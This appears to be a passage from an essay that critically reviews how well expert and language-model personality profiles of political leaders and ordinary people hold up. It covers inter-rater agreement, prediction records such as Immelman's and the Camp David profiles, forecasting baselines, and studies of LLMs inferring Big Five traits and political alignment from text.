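These numbers are lower than Hermann's but more informative, because they reflect differences between presidents, so an expert can't score well just by describing a typical one. Agreement is highest on traits that a president displays in public and much lower on private insecurity, which an opponent might most want to know about.

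Averaging the experts' ratings makes them more reliable. If any two experts' ratings correlate at .33, the average of four has a reliability of about .66 by the standard formula. If they correlate at .68, the reliability is about .89. But averaging only removes errors that differ from one expert to the next. None of these experts had met Lincoln. They had read the same letters and one another's books, and they knew how his presidency ended, whatever period the questionnaire asked about. Their agreement is good evidence about Lincoln's reputation, which a language model trained on the same books could also reproduce.

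### Seven Belgians on Donald Trump

A living president who talks constantly should be easier to judge. In April 2018, Joly and Hofmans asked 11 Belgian journalists and academics who comment on American politics to rate Donald Trump on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire (*How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, 2023). Seven did. One of the others declined because, not being a psychologist, he or she did not feel competent to judge anyone's personality.

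The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Krippendorff recommended at least .80, or .667 for tentative conclusions. The experts reached .71 on the agreeableness items, .53 on extraversion, .47 on both openness and neuroticism, and .31 on conscientiousness. Across all 60 items, alpha was .56.

Joly and Hofmans conclude that the experts disagreed substantially, but the experts mostly agreed that Trump was energetic. Their activity ratings averaged 4.04 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only .74. Joly and Hofmans were surprised that alpha was only .03 for activity, which should be easy to observe, and misread it as showing that the experts "differed tremendously". Alpha compares the disagreement on each item with the spread of all the ratings, and it was low here because the ratings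 varied very little between items.

The published figures imply that an expert's rating of a single item typically differed from the experts' average by about 0.7 points for activity and 0.9 points for agreeableness. In scale points, the experts disagreed slightly more on agreeableness, even though it had the highest alpha. Its alpha was high because its items drew answers from both ends of the scale.

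This is similar to the problem with Hermann's correlation. When researchers study one leader, agreement depends heavily on which questions they ask. Joly and Hofmans mention a better design, in which the same experts rate several politicians and the researcher checks whether they place Trump in the same position relative to the others.

### Raters' own politics

Joly and Hofmans chose Belgian raters partly because the raters had never voted for or worked for an American party. American raters are less detached. In *Personality profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump*, Wright and Tomlinson (2018) found that raters' political orientation correlated strongly with their ratings of both candidates. They also found that a panel of experts surveyed by Alessandro Nai and Jürgen Maier rated Trump as less conscientious and less agreeable than even the Clinton voters in their own sample did.

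Nai and Maier (2021) replied with several new surveys in *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?*. They asked 200 scholars of American politics to rate Trump after the 2018 midterm elections, and compared these ratings with those of 1,218 American citizens and 201 Dutch students. Each pair of numbers below gives the average rating from left-leaning and then right-leaning raters, on a scale from 1 to 7.

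| Trait | US experts | Dutch students | US citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 6.2 / 6.0 | 5.9 / 5.7 | 5.9 / 6.1 |
| Agreeableness | 1.2 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 3.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.9 / 2.3 | 2.5 / 3.4 | 2.3 / 5.0 |
| Emotional stability | 1.5 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 2.9 | 1.8 / 3.8 |

Left-leaning and right-leaning raters agree that Trump is an extravert, a trait that is neither flattering nor unflattering. On conscientiousness, left-leaning and right-leaning citizens differ by nearly three points, while experts on the left and right differ by less than half a point. Nai and Maier conclude that ideology affects experts' ratings only modestly, and that polarised voters' ratings are a poor standard for judging them.

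They are right about the voters. There is less evidence on the experts, because only 14 of the 200 placed themselves on the right. A panel with so few members on the right can agree closely and still share a bias. However, politics alone doesn't explain the gap between experts and the public, since centrist experts rated Trump's conscientiousness at 2.0 while centrist citizens rated it at 3.5.

Nai and Maier also argue that the Dutch students, who are outside American politics, saw Trump much as the experts did. The two profiles have the same general shape, with very high extraversion and narcissism and very low agreeableness, but on seven of the eight traits in the surveys, the students' average was closer to the American public's than to the experts'. For example, the students rated Trump's agreeableness at 2.4, compared with 2.2 from the public and 1.3 from the experts. The students answered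 on a different scale, which the researchers converted, so small gaps may mean nothing. Still, the experts seem to have seen a more extreme Trump than less involved observers did. They may have known more about him or disliked him more, and the surveys can't separate these explanations.

Comparing leaders would help here too. *Donald Trump, Populism, and the Age of Extremes* (Nai, Martínez i Coma and Maier, 2019) compares expert ratings of Trump with those of 21 other populist leaders and 82 mainstream candidates. This shows whether Trump's ratings are unusual for a politician, or for a populist. But they are still ratings of perceived personality, and academics in every country may perceive the populists they oppose in much the same way.

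### Self-reports and close colleagues

It would be better to check profiles against the judgments of people who see the politician in private, or of the politician himself. Neither source is fully accurate, but a politician and his chief of staff are likely to make different mistakes. If a profile written from speeches agreed with both, it would be less likely that the agreement came from shared press coverage.

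Researchers have persuaded some politicians, mostly below the top level, to answer questionnaires. In *Do voters get it right?*, Wyatt and Silvester (2018) collected self-ratings from 138 British local politicians on the same 240-item inventory that the presidential experts used. Colleagues on the council and in the local administration then anonymously rated each politician's effectiveness. More agreeable politicians won a larger share of the vote, but their colleagues considered them less effective. Colleagues rated conscientious politicians as more effective, though these politicians did no better at the polls. Observers' ratings of the politicians' faces predicted votes but not effectiveness.

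So the qualities that appeal to voters can be useless or even misleading as a guide to how someone works with other people, which is a reason to distrust profiles built on public impressions. The colleagues rated performance, not personality, so the study doesn't measure how well politicians and their colleagues agree about the politicians' traits.

Other surveys of politicians suggest that self-reports and expert ratings can differ widely. In the research that Birkenmaier and Lechner cite, politicians described themselves as unusually agreeable. But Lilienfeld and colleagues found that the experts rated US presidents 0.74 standard deviations above the population on core psychopathic traits, which consist largely of low agreeableness. Presidents may really be less agreeable than ordinary politicians. Politicians may also flatter themselves on questionnaires, or biographers may find ruthlessness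 more interesting to write about than kindness.

The closest comparison comes from business, where Gow and colleagues checked their language-based scores for chief executives against employees' ratings. They calculated the correlations across executives, so giving every executive the same typical profile could not have produced one. None was higher than .49, and many of the employees may have known their boss only slightly. Even so, these correlations are a more realistic guide than 0.84 to how well a profile made from public speech can distinguish one leader from another.

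## Have predictions made from human profiles come true?

A negotiator mostly wants to know what a leader will do, and a profile that matches colleagues' opinions of him may not help much with that. Profilers often point out that a leader's past decisions fit his personality, which is weak evidence that a profile can predict, because they already know what he decided and can pick the trait that fits.

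Woodrow Wilson refused to compromise with the Senate over the League of Nations treaty, though compromise would have served his own goals, and the Senate rejected the treaty. There are at least three explanations for his refusal, which Winter compares in a chapter of *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (Post, 2003). Alexander and Juliette George blamed a perfectionist father, who left Wilson with low self-esteem and a need to dominate. Sigmund Freud and the diplomat William Bullitt thought Wilson had repressed his aggression towards his father and turned it on his associates. Weinstein blamed a series of strokes. All three theories fit the refusal, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Winter also warns against explaining Wilson's stubbornness by a compulsive personality and then citing the stubbornness as proof of that personality.

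A prediction leaves less room for adjustment, provided that somebody recorded it before the event and made clear what would prove it wrong.

### Traits and foreign policy

Hermann's 1980 study compared the traits of 45 heads of government with what their governments did abroad. According to Winter's chapter, governments with nationalistic and distrustful leaders tended to be strongly hostile towards other nations and reluctant to commit resources. Leaders who believed they could control events also avoided commitments, perhaps to keep their options open. Governments whose leaders scored high on complexity were friendlier to other nations, which were friendlier in return.

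Hermann also argued that a leader's interest in foreign policy strengthens the effect of personality, while training and experience weaken it. This makes sense, because a president who cares about foreign affairs is more likely to make the decisions himself, and an experienced one has learned the standard responses.

Winter reports the direction of these relationships but not their strength. The traits and the behaviour also overlap somewhat, since Hermann scores distrust from suspicious remarks about outsiders and one of the outcomes was expressed hostility towards other nations.

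A bigger difficulty is that the leaders governed different countries. If a prime minister's neighbours threaten to invade, he has good reason to sound distrustful and his government has good reason to be hostile, so the correlation would appear even if his personality made no difference. Hermann also related traits to behaviour that had already happened, so the study could suggest predictions but couldn't show that they would succeed.

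Lloyd Etheredge avoided the problem of comparing different countries by examining disagreements among American presidents and their foreign policy advisers between 1898 and 1968. Both sides of each disagreement served the same country and faced the same situation, so the situation alone can't explain why they disagreed. Judges rated the men's traits from biographical excerpts with names and other identifying details hidden. The more dominant men tended to favour threats and military force, and the more extraverted ones tended to favour cooperation with the Soviet Union.

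This is better evidence than Hermann's that personality affects decisions. But the biographers knew what each man had argued for, and may have described an advocate of war as domineering for that reason. Hiding the names from the judges doesn't remove this bias. Etheredge also got a similar result for dominance from more than 200 living officials, who took personality tests and said what they would do in hypothetical crises.

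Other researchers have looked for warning signs in leaders' language. Integrative complexity measures how far a speaker or writer recognises different points of view and connects them. Peter Suedfeld and his colleagues scored three decades of United Nations speeches on the Middle East and found that complexity fell before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. It also fell in 1976, when no war followed. A study of Japanese documents found no fall in the months before Pearl Harbor, but a later study of nine surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, did find a fall among the attackers.

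Four wars after five falls would be a good record for a warning system, but the researchers already knew when the wars had started. An analyst at the time would have had to decide how large a fall should cause alarm and how long to wait before calling the alarm false. The falls may also reflect a government's decision to attack rather than a lasting trait of its leader. In that case, they would be useful to an intelligence agency but a weak test of personality profiles.

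### Bush, Gorbachev and the Gulf War

In 1991 Winter, Hermann, Walter Weintraub and Stephen Walker published profiles of George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, and then a follow-up evaluating their predictions. The profile described Bush as a "peacemaker" who was not inclined to pursue political ends through violence, but also as impulsive and likely to react with anger if he felt threatened by someone he saw as unlike himself. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Bush went to war in January 1991.

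The follow-up argued that predictions from a profile must be "conditionally hedged" because situations change unpredictably. In other words, a profile can be used to predict what a leader will do if something happens, but not whether it will happen. That is reasonable, and Bush did face the kind of threat the profile described. But Winter's chapter gives no rule for what would have counted against the profile. Relying on sanctions would have fit the profile's description of Bush as a peacemaker, and going to war fit its description of him as impulsive when threatened.

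According to the same chapter, Hermann's own studies of Bush, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan provided "striking confirmation" of her model. The table lists the main claims from both projects alongside what people already knew.

| Claim | Behaviour that seems to fit | What his record or situation already suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Bush prefers peaceful means | Early cooperation with Gorbachev | Relations with Moscow were already improving |
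| Bush reacts angrily to threats from people unlike himself | The Gulf War | Iraq had seized an oil-rich state and threatened American interests |
| Bush is a mediator | He offered Congress his hand in his inaugural address | New presidents commonly call for unity |
| Gorbachev will use any means or help to improve his country | Radical reform | He had been promoting reform since the mid-1980s |
| Reagan is both "expansionist" and "developmental" | The invasion of Grenada, and a build-up of American strength | He had campaigned on rebuilding the armed forces |

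Hermann labeled Reagan both expansionist and developmental, which makes the profile especially hard to disprove. An expansionist leader wants control over more territory, resources or people, while a developmental leader wants to improve his own country with help from others. The profile would therefore fit a president who invades an island as well as one who works with his allies.

An event supports a profile only to the extent that the profile made the event more likely than it already seemed. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of presidents would have gone to war in Bush's position, and his profile put his own chance at 90%. The war would then favour the profile by only 9 to 8. Peace would have counted against it by 2 to 1, because the profile put the chance of peace at 10% instead of 20%. A profile that gives no probabilities can't gain or lose support in this way.

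Both papers appeared in 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so any claim about how Bush would respond to a threat counts as a prediction only if it was recorded before the invasion.

### A double-digit victory that didn't happen

The political psychologist Aubrey Immelman has done more than most profilers to put his predictions on record. In 2000 he directed the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics at two Minnesota colleges, whose *Election 2000 Reporters' Tipsheet* called his predictions "research hypotheses to be tested prospectively against actual outcomes".

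On 18 August 2000 the unit announced Immelman's forecast in *Presidential Scholar Predicts Election Outcome*. He predicted that George W. Bush would beat Al Gore by at least ten percentage points, much as Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter in 1980. He also expected Gore to miss the usual rise in the polls after his party's convention. Bush narrowly won the presidency in the Electoral College, but Gore won the popular vote in November by about half a point, so the forecast of the margin was wrong by more than ten points.

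Four days after the announcement, the unit added softer predictions about the polls on Labor Day, in early September. Bush would be within about three points of 47% and Gore within about three points of 38%, so Bush's lead could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points. A "judicious prediction" was 44% to 41%, and the worst case for Gore was 50% to 35%. These predictions concerned a poll rather than the election, and a defender of the forecasts could choose among them.

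On 10 December, with the result still in dispute, Immelman reviewed his record in a newspaper column, *Theories on personality pan out* (2000). He checked his predictions only against how the candidates had behaved during the campaign, and didn't mention the double-digit forecast. He did acknowledge Gore's narrow lead in the popular vote and attributed it to the prosperous economy cancelling out Bush's advantage in personality, although the economy had been just as prosperous in August.

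Immelman also credited Bush with "erasing Gore's post-convention bounce". He had expected Gore not to get this rise in the polls, but the column presents its disappearance as evidence that he understood Bush's strengths.

Immelman's claims about behaviour are harder to score. In a July conference paper, *The political personalities of 2000 U.S. presidential candidates*, he warned that Gore, as president, might dogmatically pursue "personal policy preferences despite legislative or public disapproval". By December, Immelman saw "glimmerings" of the same tendency in Gore's fight over the Florida recount. But most candidates who had won the popular vote and were a few hundred votes short in the deciding state would probably fight. If Gore had conceded early, Immelman could have cited his earlier description of Gore as dutiful.

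Immelman's claim that Bush would favour loyalty and personal connections over competence has a similar problem. His first example is Dick Cheney, who led the search for a running mate and was then chosen himself. The choice suggests that personal connections mattered, but Cheney was a former defence secretary, so he is a poor example of someone chosen despite a lack of competence. The column also gives no date for the original claim, so readers can't tell whether Immelman made it before Bush picked Cheney in July.

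Some of his predictions were more accurate. In 1996 he said that Bill Clinton would be "susceptible to scandal" in a second term, and two years later the House of Representatives impeached Clinton over his attempts to conceal an affair. Clinton's history of scandals made this easier to foresee, but the prediction was correct, and it was about the kind of thing profiles are supposed to help predict.

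The Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics later said that Immelman's electability index had correctly predicted every presidential election since 1996, before the Super Tuesday primaries, and had projected that Donald Trump would win in 2016. This counts 2000 as a success because Bush became president. Immelman had said in March 1999 that Bush would beat Gore, and many forecasters got 2016 wrong. But sitting presidents won in 1996, 2004 and 2012, so always picking the incumbent would also have been right in those years. Someone guessing at random between the two parties would get all three of the other elections (2000, 2008 and 2016) right one time in eight.

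The index also uses candidates' perceived personalities to predict how people will vote. A correct prediction would mean that Immelman knew what voters like, but it would be little help in predicting what the winner will do in office.

Immelman at least published predictions that others can check. Experts who judge their own records from memory can rate themselves however they like. In August 1991, after hardliners moved against Gorbachev, the Soviet analyst Arnold Horelick told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had just watched a television commentator who had been "wrong all along claiming to have been right".

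### Profiles written for governments

The most famous prediction in a government profile is that Hitler would kill himself. Before Walter Langer wrote his 1943 study, the head of the Office of Strategic Services asked him what Hitler might do "if things begin to go against him". Langer considered several possibilities and thought suicide the most likely. Hitler killed himself about two years later. But Joseph Goebbels, Heinrich Himmler and Hermann Göring also killed themselves, so knowing that Hitler was a leading Nazi who had lost the war may have been nearly as useful for predicting his suicide as knowing about his childhood.

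There is little evidence that the study helped anyone. Post's book says that the study's influence on the war is unclear, and that Langer didn't know how far decision makers had relied on it. Bryant Wedge summarised a CIA panel's assessment of Nikita Khrushchev for President Kennedy before the two leaders' 1961 summit, but didn't know who had read his memo.

In a footnote to his article on Camp David, Post describes a study of the Bolivian president René Barrientos. It concluded that his need to prove himself as a man would probably make him "burn himself out before his time". Soon afterwards Barrientos flew his helicopter into a power line and died. The prediction was vague enough that a coup, a heart attack or a scandal could also have fitted it. Barrientos had come to power in a coup, so an early end to his presidency was always plausible. Post tells the story half-jokingly, in a list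 of leaders who died, lost power or came under attack around the time his unit studied them. Several of the others had heart attacks, strokes or poor health, which a doctor might have predicted better than a profiler.

The best testimony is for the Camp David profiles. Carter wrote in his memoirs that studying them brought "rich dividends", and in 2013, when the CIA declassified the documents, he told AP that they had helped him prepare. According to Post's book, the paper on Sadat and Begin's contrasting styles influenced Carter's decision to act as a go-between and limit their direct contact. That may be true, but Carter brought the two men together at the start and separated them only after those meetings went badly. He might have done the same without the paper, having seen them quarrel.

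The profiles' predictions had mixed results. Sadat made several tactical concessions, as his profile had suggested. Begin's profile had stressed his growing rigidity, yet he agreed to give up the Sinai settlements. Post later wrote that the "special circumstances" of the summit had temporarily narrowed the differences between the two men. He may be right, but a negotiator would have needed to know that before the summit.

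Camp David is also an unusual case. Post told The GW Hatchet (2003) that Camp David was one of the only personality studies he could discuss, because almost all his work was classified. Over the 21 years he led the CIA unit, it would probably have had some successes by luck. A fair assessment would need all of the unit's predictions, including those about leaders whose negotiations failed.

### What a profile has to beat

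Political experts in general have a poor record of forecasting. In 1988, Philip Tetlock asked them to forecast events up to five years ahead, including whether a coup would remove Gorbachev and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple actuarial models, or even chance. These models use only how often something happens in similar cases, such as how often leaders of one-party states lose power within five years.

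Tetlock wasn't testing personality profiles, and a good profile might have improved the forecasts. But his result is a reason not to assume that an expert's knowledge of a leader helps much in predicting what the leader will do until someone has compared the expert's forecasts with those of a simple rule.

Even a question that sounds clear needs a scoring rule agreed in advance. In August 1991, coup plotters held Gorbachev for three days before he returned to office. He resigned in December as the Soviet Union broke up. One forecaster could say that the coup had failed, and another that it had led to his resignation.

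Chance is too easy a baseline. Suppose a profiler predicts whether a foreign minister will accept or reject each of 20 proposals, and ministers in that post usually reject 80% of them. Someone who knows only this rate can say "reject" every time, relying entirely on stereotype accuracy, and expect to get 16 right. A profiler who gets 15 right (75%) beats chance but does worse than someone who knows nothing about this particular minister.

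The minister's own record is a harder baseline to beat. Post writes that a person's past responses in similar circumstances are, other things being equal, the best basis for prediction. If this minister has rejected 90% of earlier proposals, always predicting "reject" should be right for about 18 of the 20, without any theory of his personality. The forecast about Sadat's concessions was based partly on this kind of record, since Henry Kissinger had already seen Sadat override his advisers to make a deal. A profile adds something if it can identify the two proposals the minister will accept.

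Probabilities make it possible to reward this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the minister rejects 18 of the 20 proposals, a forecaster who always gives a 90% chance of rejection scores 0.09. One who gives a 95% chance of rejection for each of the 18 rejected proposals and 40% for each of the two accepted ones scores about 0.02.

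Profiles should be most useful when a leader's past behavior offers the least guidance. Post's book cites the political scientist Fred Greenstein's view that personality matters especially in unstable or ambiguous situations with no clear precedents. Such situations are rare for any one leader. Researchers can test digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as a specific real person, against thousands of survey answers, but a leader attends far too few summits for a comparable test. A test would need roughly 110 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a profiler who is right 90% of the time from a simple rule that is right 80% of the time. Those predictions would have to cover many leaders, and someone would have to record them before the outcomes are known.

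## Language models reading ordinary people's text, tested against questionnaires

Leaders attend too few summits for researchers to test a profile well, but thousands of ordinary people have filled in personality questionnaires and let researchers read what they write. Most tests of language models as profilers therefore follow the same design. Each person answers a questionnaire, a model reads some of that person's text and rates them on the Big Five, usually from 1 to 5, and the researcher correlates the two sets of scores across people. Most of these tests are "zero-shot", meaning the model gets an instruction but no scored examples.

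Because the correlation is across people, a model can't raise it by giving everyone the same generic profile, but it could still do so by using group stereotypes, such as what students or firefighters tend to be like.

### Facebook posts

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) reports an early test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were given the last 200 status updates, about 3,400 words per person, of 1,000 adults who had answered a 100-item questionnaire through a Facebook app. Their estimates had an average correlation with self-reports of .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4. The overall average of .29 would put someone on the correct side of the median about 59% of the time. Earlier researchers had reached an average of .37 with a model trained specifically for this task on the same kind of posts.

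The ratings were repeatable. When Peters and Matz asked for the same rating three times, the answers correlated at .73 to .96, depending on the trait and the model.

For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had also filled in a questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at .30 on average, so Peters and Matz conclude that the models were on par with human observers. The averages support this, but the friends answered only ten questions, and with 68 people the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .30 runs from about .07 to .51. Agreement was higher, at about .40, in the larger body of research on friends and relatives described earlier.

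### When the chatbot asks the questions

Status updates contain whatever users chose to post. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested what happens when the model can influence what people talk about. They randomly varied the instructions given to a chatbot running on GPT-4, and had 566 Americans each send it 15 messages and then answer a 60-item questionnaire.

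| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out and judge the user's personality | .44 | .25 to .64 |
| Get to know the user | .22 | .07 to .37 |
| Act as a helpful assistant | .12 | .00 to .21 |

The participants did not know the study's purpose. Those whose personality the chatbot was assessing found the conversation about as natural and pleasant as did those it was only getting to know.

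The model and the questionnaire were the same in every condition, so the differences must come from what people said. But a chatbot that asks people whether they plan ahead is giving them an informal questionnaire. The whole session typically took less than 20 minutes, and someone who had just described himself as a planner may have ticked the matching box. Part of the .44 may therefore reflect how consistently people describe themselves twice in a row.

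In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 participants each had 20 short guided chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait, and then answered a 50-item questionnaire. Correlations between the chat-based and questionnaire scores ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. These results fit the earlier experiment, but with so few participants, the true correlation for extraversion could be anywhere from about .30 to .77.

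Matšenas and colleagues also describe the chat and questionnaire scores as statistically equivalent on three traits, because the average scores did not differ significantly. That doesn't establish equivalence, since a study of 33 people will miss many real differences, and two methods can produce the same average while scoring every individual differently. The participants rated both sets of results at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but this is also weak evidence because people readily accept plausible descriptions of themselves.

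### Interviews and diaries

Two recent studies of zero-shot models reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 555 interviews with American adults from five studies of stress. (It is the published version of *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, cited earlier as an example of reliability without validity.) The interviewees included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students. They described the previous day, then answered questions about, for example, a frightening event or how they coped with their work. Of the interviewees, 518 had also completed the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two items per trait.

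Four models read the transcripts: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, and 70-billion-parameter models from Meta and DeepSeek. The highest correlation for any trait was .25, for GPT-4.1 mini on conscientiousness, and some correlations were negative.

Randomness doesn't explain the models' poor match with the questionnaires. GPT-4.1 mini's ratings agreed at .81 to 1.00 over three runs on 50 of the interviews. Different models also agreed reasonably well with one another, at .54 to .76 on the traits reported. They seem to have used the same cues, which were poor evidence of how the speakers saw themselves. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their agreement to between .11 and .34 without consistently improving their accuracy.

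Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had much better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They gave seven commercial models transcripts of people saying whatever came to mind and of daily video diaries. The agreement between the models' scores and people's self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, such as the agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others who know the person. Averaging the models' scores worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

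*Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan's press release about the study, opens with the idea that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends. It later acknowledges that the researchers did not test AI against the judgments of friends or family. The comparison is with friends in other studies, who rated different people.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with 108 of the diary-keepers. Six newer models scored them on psychological problems, such as negative emotion and antagonism, instead of the Big Five.

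| | Stress interviews | Video diaries (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 518 | 108 |
| Text per person | About 3,000 words from one session | About 1,800 words, usually over two to three weeks |
| Self-report | Ten items, once | 81 items, every day |
| Model scores | Each model separately | Average of six models |
| Correlation | .25 at best | .42 on average, from .32 to .61 |

Ringwald and colleagues statistically removed some of the day-to-day noise before calculating the correlation, so the .42 makes the models look slightly better than they are, but the gap is still large.

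### What explains the gap

The interviews were longer, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues cut their transcripts to different lengths. With the first 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini was below .06 on most traits. It did best with 1,000 words, reaching about .22 on agreeableness, and did no better with the full interview.

Random error in the short questionnaire is a more promising explanation, but it accounts for only a small part of the low correlations. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), the same group's second paper on the interviews, reports that the internal consistency of the two-item scales ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. Correcting the best result for this error raises it only from .25 to .30. In the second paper, GPT-5 mini's zero-shot correlations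 averaged about .01 across the five traits, which is too low for any such correction to bring them to .40.

Weak models are also an unlikely cause. GPT-5 mini is a small model, but GPT-3.5 is much older and still managed .27 on Facebook posts. Averaging several models would not have rescued the interviews either. If each of k models correlates at r with the self-reports, and the models correlate at ρ with one another, the average of their scores correlates with the self-reports at

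r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With seven models, r = .10 and ρ = .65, the result is only .12. The models' errors are too similar to cancel out.

In the 2025 study, the researchers created an avoidable problem by removing punctuation and a standard list of common words, including "I" and "not", from the transcripts before giving them to the models. "I was not worried" becomes "worried", which would mislead any reader. For the second paper they kept the transcripts in conversational form, but GPT-5 mini still got no higher than .16.

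That leaves the kind of text, which is probably the main reason. An interview about one bad event may reveal more about the event than about the person. In one case, a model rated a student's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5 after reading about their week of recruitment events and group activities, while the student's own rating was 2.0. Two weeks of diaries would average out a few unusual days. Zhu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people reveal more when they can talk about whatever they like. The chatbot experiment supports the general point that the kind of text matters, since changing what people talked about raised the correlation from .12 to .44.

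The two groups also gave their models different instructions. Wright's group asked the models to answer as the person would, which may work better when they are scored against the person's own answers. Running the same models with the same instructions on both sets of transcripts would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### What training adds

Models generally do better if researchers first fine-tune them on text from people whose questionnaire scores are known. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared several ways of scoring written answers. Fine-tuned models agreed most with self-reports, and zero-shot models, which get no such training, agreed least. Writing prompts aimed at a particular trait also worked better than generic ones, because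 people wrote more that was relevant to the trait.

Chawota and colleagues also report an average correlation of .83, but for models trained to predict human raters' direct evaluations of the written answers. The result shows that a model can learn to judge a text as the raters do, which is easier than predicting how the writer would fill in a questionnaire.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, used GPT-4 and four small open models, all zero-shot, to classify each trait as present or absent in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. No combination of model and instruction was consistently reliable, and none beat the best systems that predate large language models.

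The second paper on the stress interviews reports the most striking fine-tuning result. After training on 80% of the participants, GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness on the remaining 20%, though it was slightly worse than guessing on openness. The .72 looks too high, because correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability raises it to .86, roughly twice the agreement between friends, from a single interview.

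The model may have learned to recognise groups. The participants came from five separate studies with different questions, so one sentence about a fire engine can reveal which study a speaker was in. If firefighters and students differ in their average conscientiousness, a model can score well by giving each person their group's average, which is stereotype accuracy again. Consistent with this, a simpler model trained on only 82 people did as well as the same model trained on 414, with average correlations of .31 and .27. Learning five group averages takes few examples, but learning how personality affects speech should take many. Zhu and colleagues suggest that they may not have tuned the simpler model properly, which is also possible. Calculating the correlations separately within each of the five groups would show which explanation is right.

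### Political alignment

Language models are better at guessing people's politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 3,511 Debate.org users who had named their party and about 2,000 Reddit users who had not. The researchers labeled the Reddit users by whether they were popular in a conservative or a Democratic community, then removed the comments from those communities.

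They measured success by the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Here guessing would score about .50 and perfect predictions 1. From a single text, GPT-4o scored .65 on Debate.org and .62 on Reddit. Combining each user's texts, and counting only those where the model was most confident, raised scores a lot. GPT-4o then reached .69 on Debate.org and .80 on Reddit using only texts on topics other than politics.

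Texts about religion, economics and science revealed more about users than texts about sport or films. The model was also more confident about texts containing words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which have picked up political associations in the United States. Its F1 scores rose with its confidence, from near .5 for the texts it was least confident about to above .8 for those it was most confident about. But in research that Di Cursi and colleagues review, GPT-4 gave unreliable answers when asked how confident it was in its personality scores.

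These figures overstate how well the method would work on the general public, because the users were mostly committed partisans and the study left out independents, who are the hardest to classify. The result is also nearly useless for elected politicians, whose party is already known. A negotiator would want to know where a politician disagrees with his party. The method could reveal more about judges, central bankers and civil servants, who often keep their politics private, but Lee and colleagues did not test it on them.

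### Flattery, gender and age

Several studies have found that models rate people too favourably. In one that Di Cursi and colleagues describe, 155 Czechs wrote four short letters each, and GPT-4 often rated their traits as high and rarely as low. One of the letters was a cover letter, which people write to look good. In the stress interviews, the models put far more of the 518 people in the top band for agreeableness and conscientiousness than had put themselves there, in some cases nearly 300 more.

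But those participants rated themselves unusually low. They averaged 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5, while people usually place themselves above the midpoint on both. People under stress may see themselves more harshly. The reverse-worded items, such as "tends to be lazy", may also have been scored incorrectly. A scoring error would explain some of the apparent flattery and could have lowered the correlations too.

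Other studies found the opposite bias. On Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overestimated neuroticism. In the chatbot experiment, GPT-4 tended to give people lower scores than they gave themselves. When Di Cursi and colleagues added detailed trait descriptions to their instructions, the models became more likely to call a trait present, which makes a profile less favorable when the trait is neuroticism. So the direction of the error seems to depend on the text and the instructions.

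Errors like these can mislead someone reading a single profile even if they don't change the correlations. That reader needs, for comparison, the scores the same model gives to similar texts by other people under the same instructions.

Gender also affects the scores. The test statistics in Peters and Matz imply that women rated themselves only about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did, while GPT-4 rated them about 0.9 standard deviations more agreeable. GPT-4 also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted, though their self-reports were not significantly higher on these traits, and it missed the difference in self-reported neuroticism. Its scores correlated with self-reports about as well among men as among women, so it could rank people of the same gender about equally well in either group, but a comparison between a female minister and her male predecessor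 could be badly wrong.

The evidence on age is less consistent. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller errors on agreeableness, while GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. But the average user was 24 and the researchers split the sample at the median age, so many of the "older" users were probably still in their twenties. Peters and colleagues found little variation by age, gender, race, education or income in the chatbot experiment, but their groups were too small to rule out differences.

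### What doesn't carry over to officials

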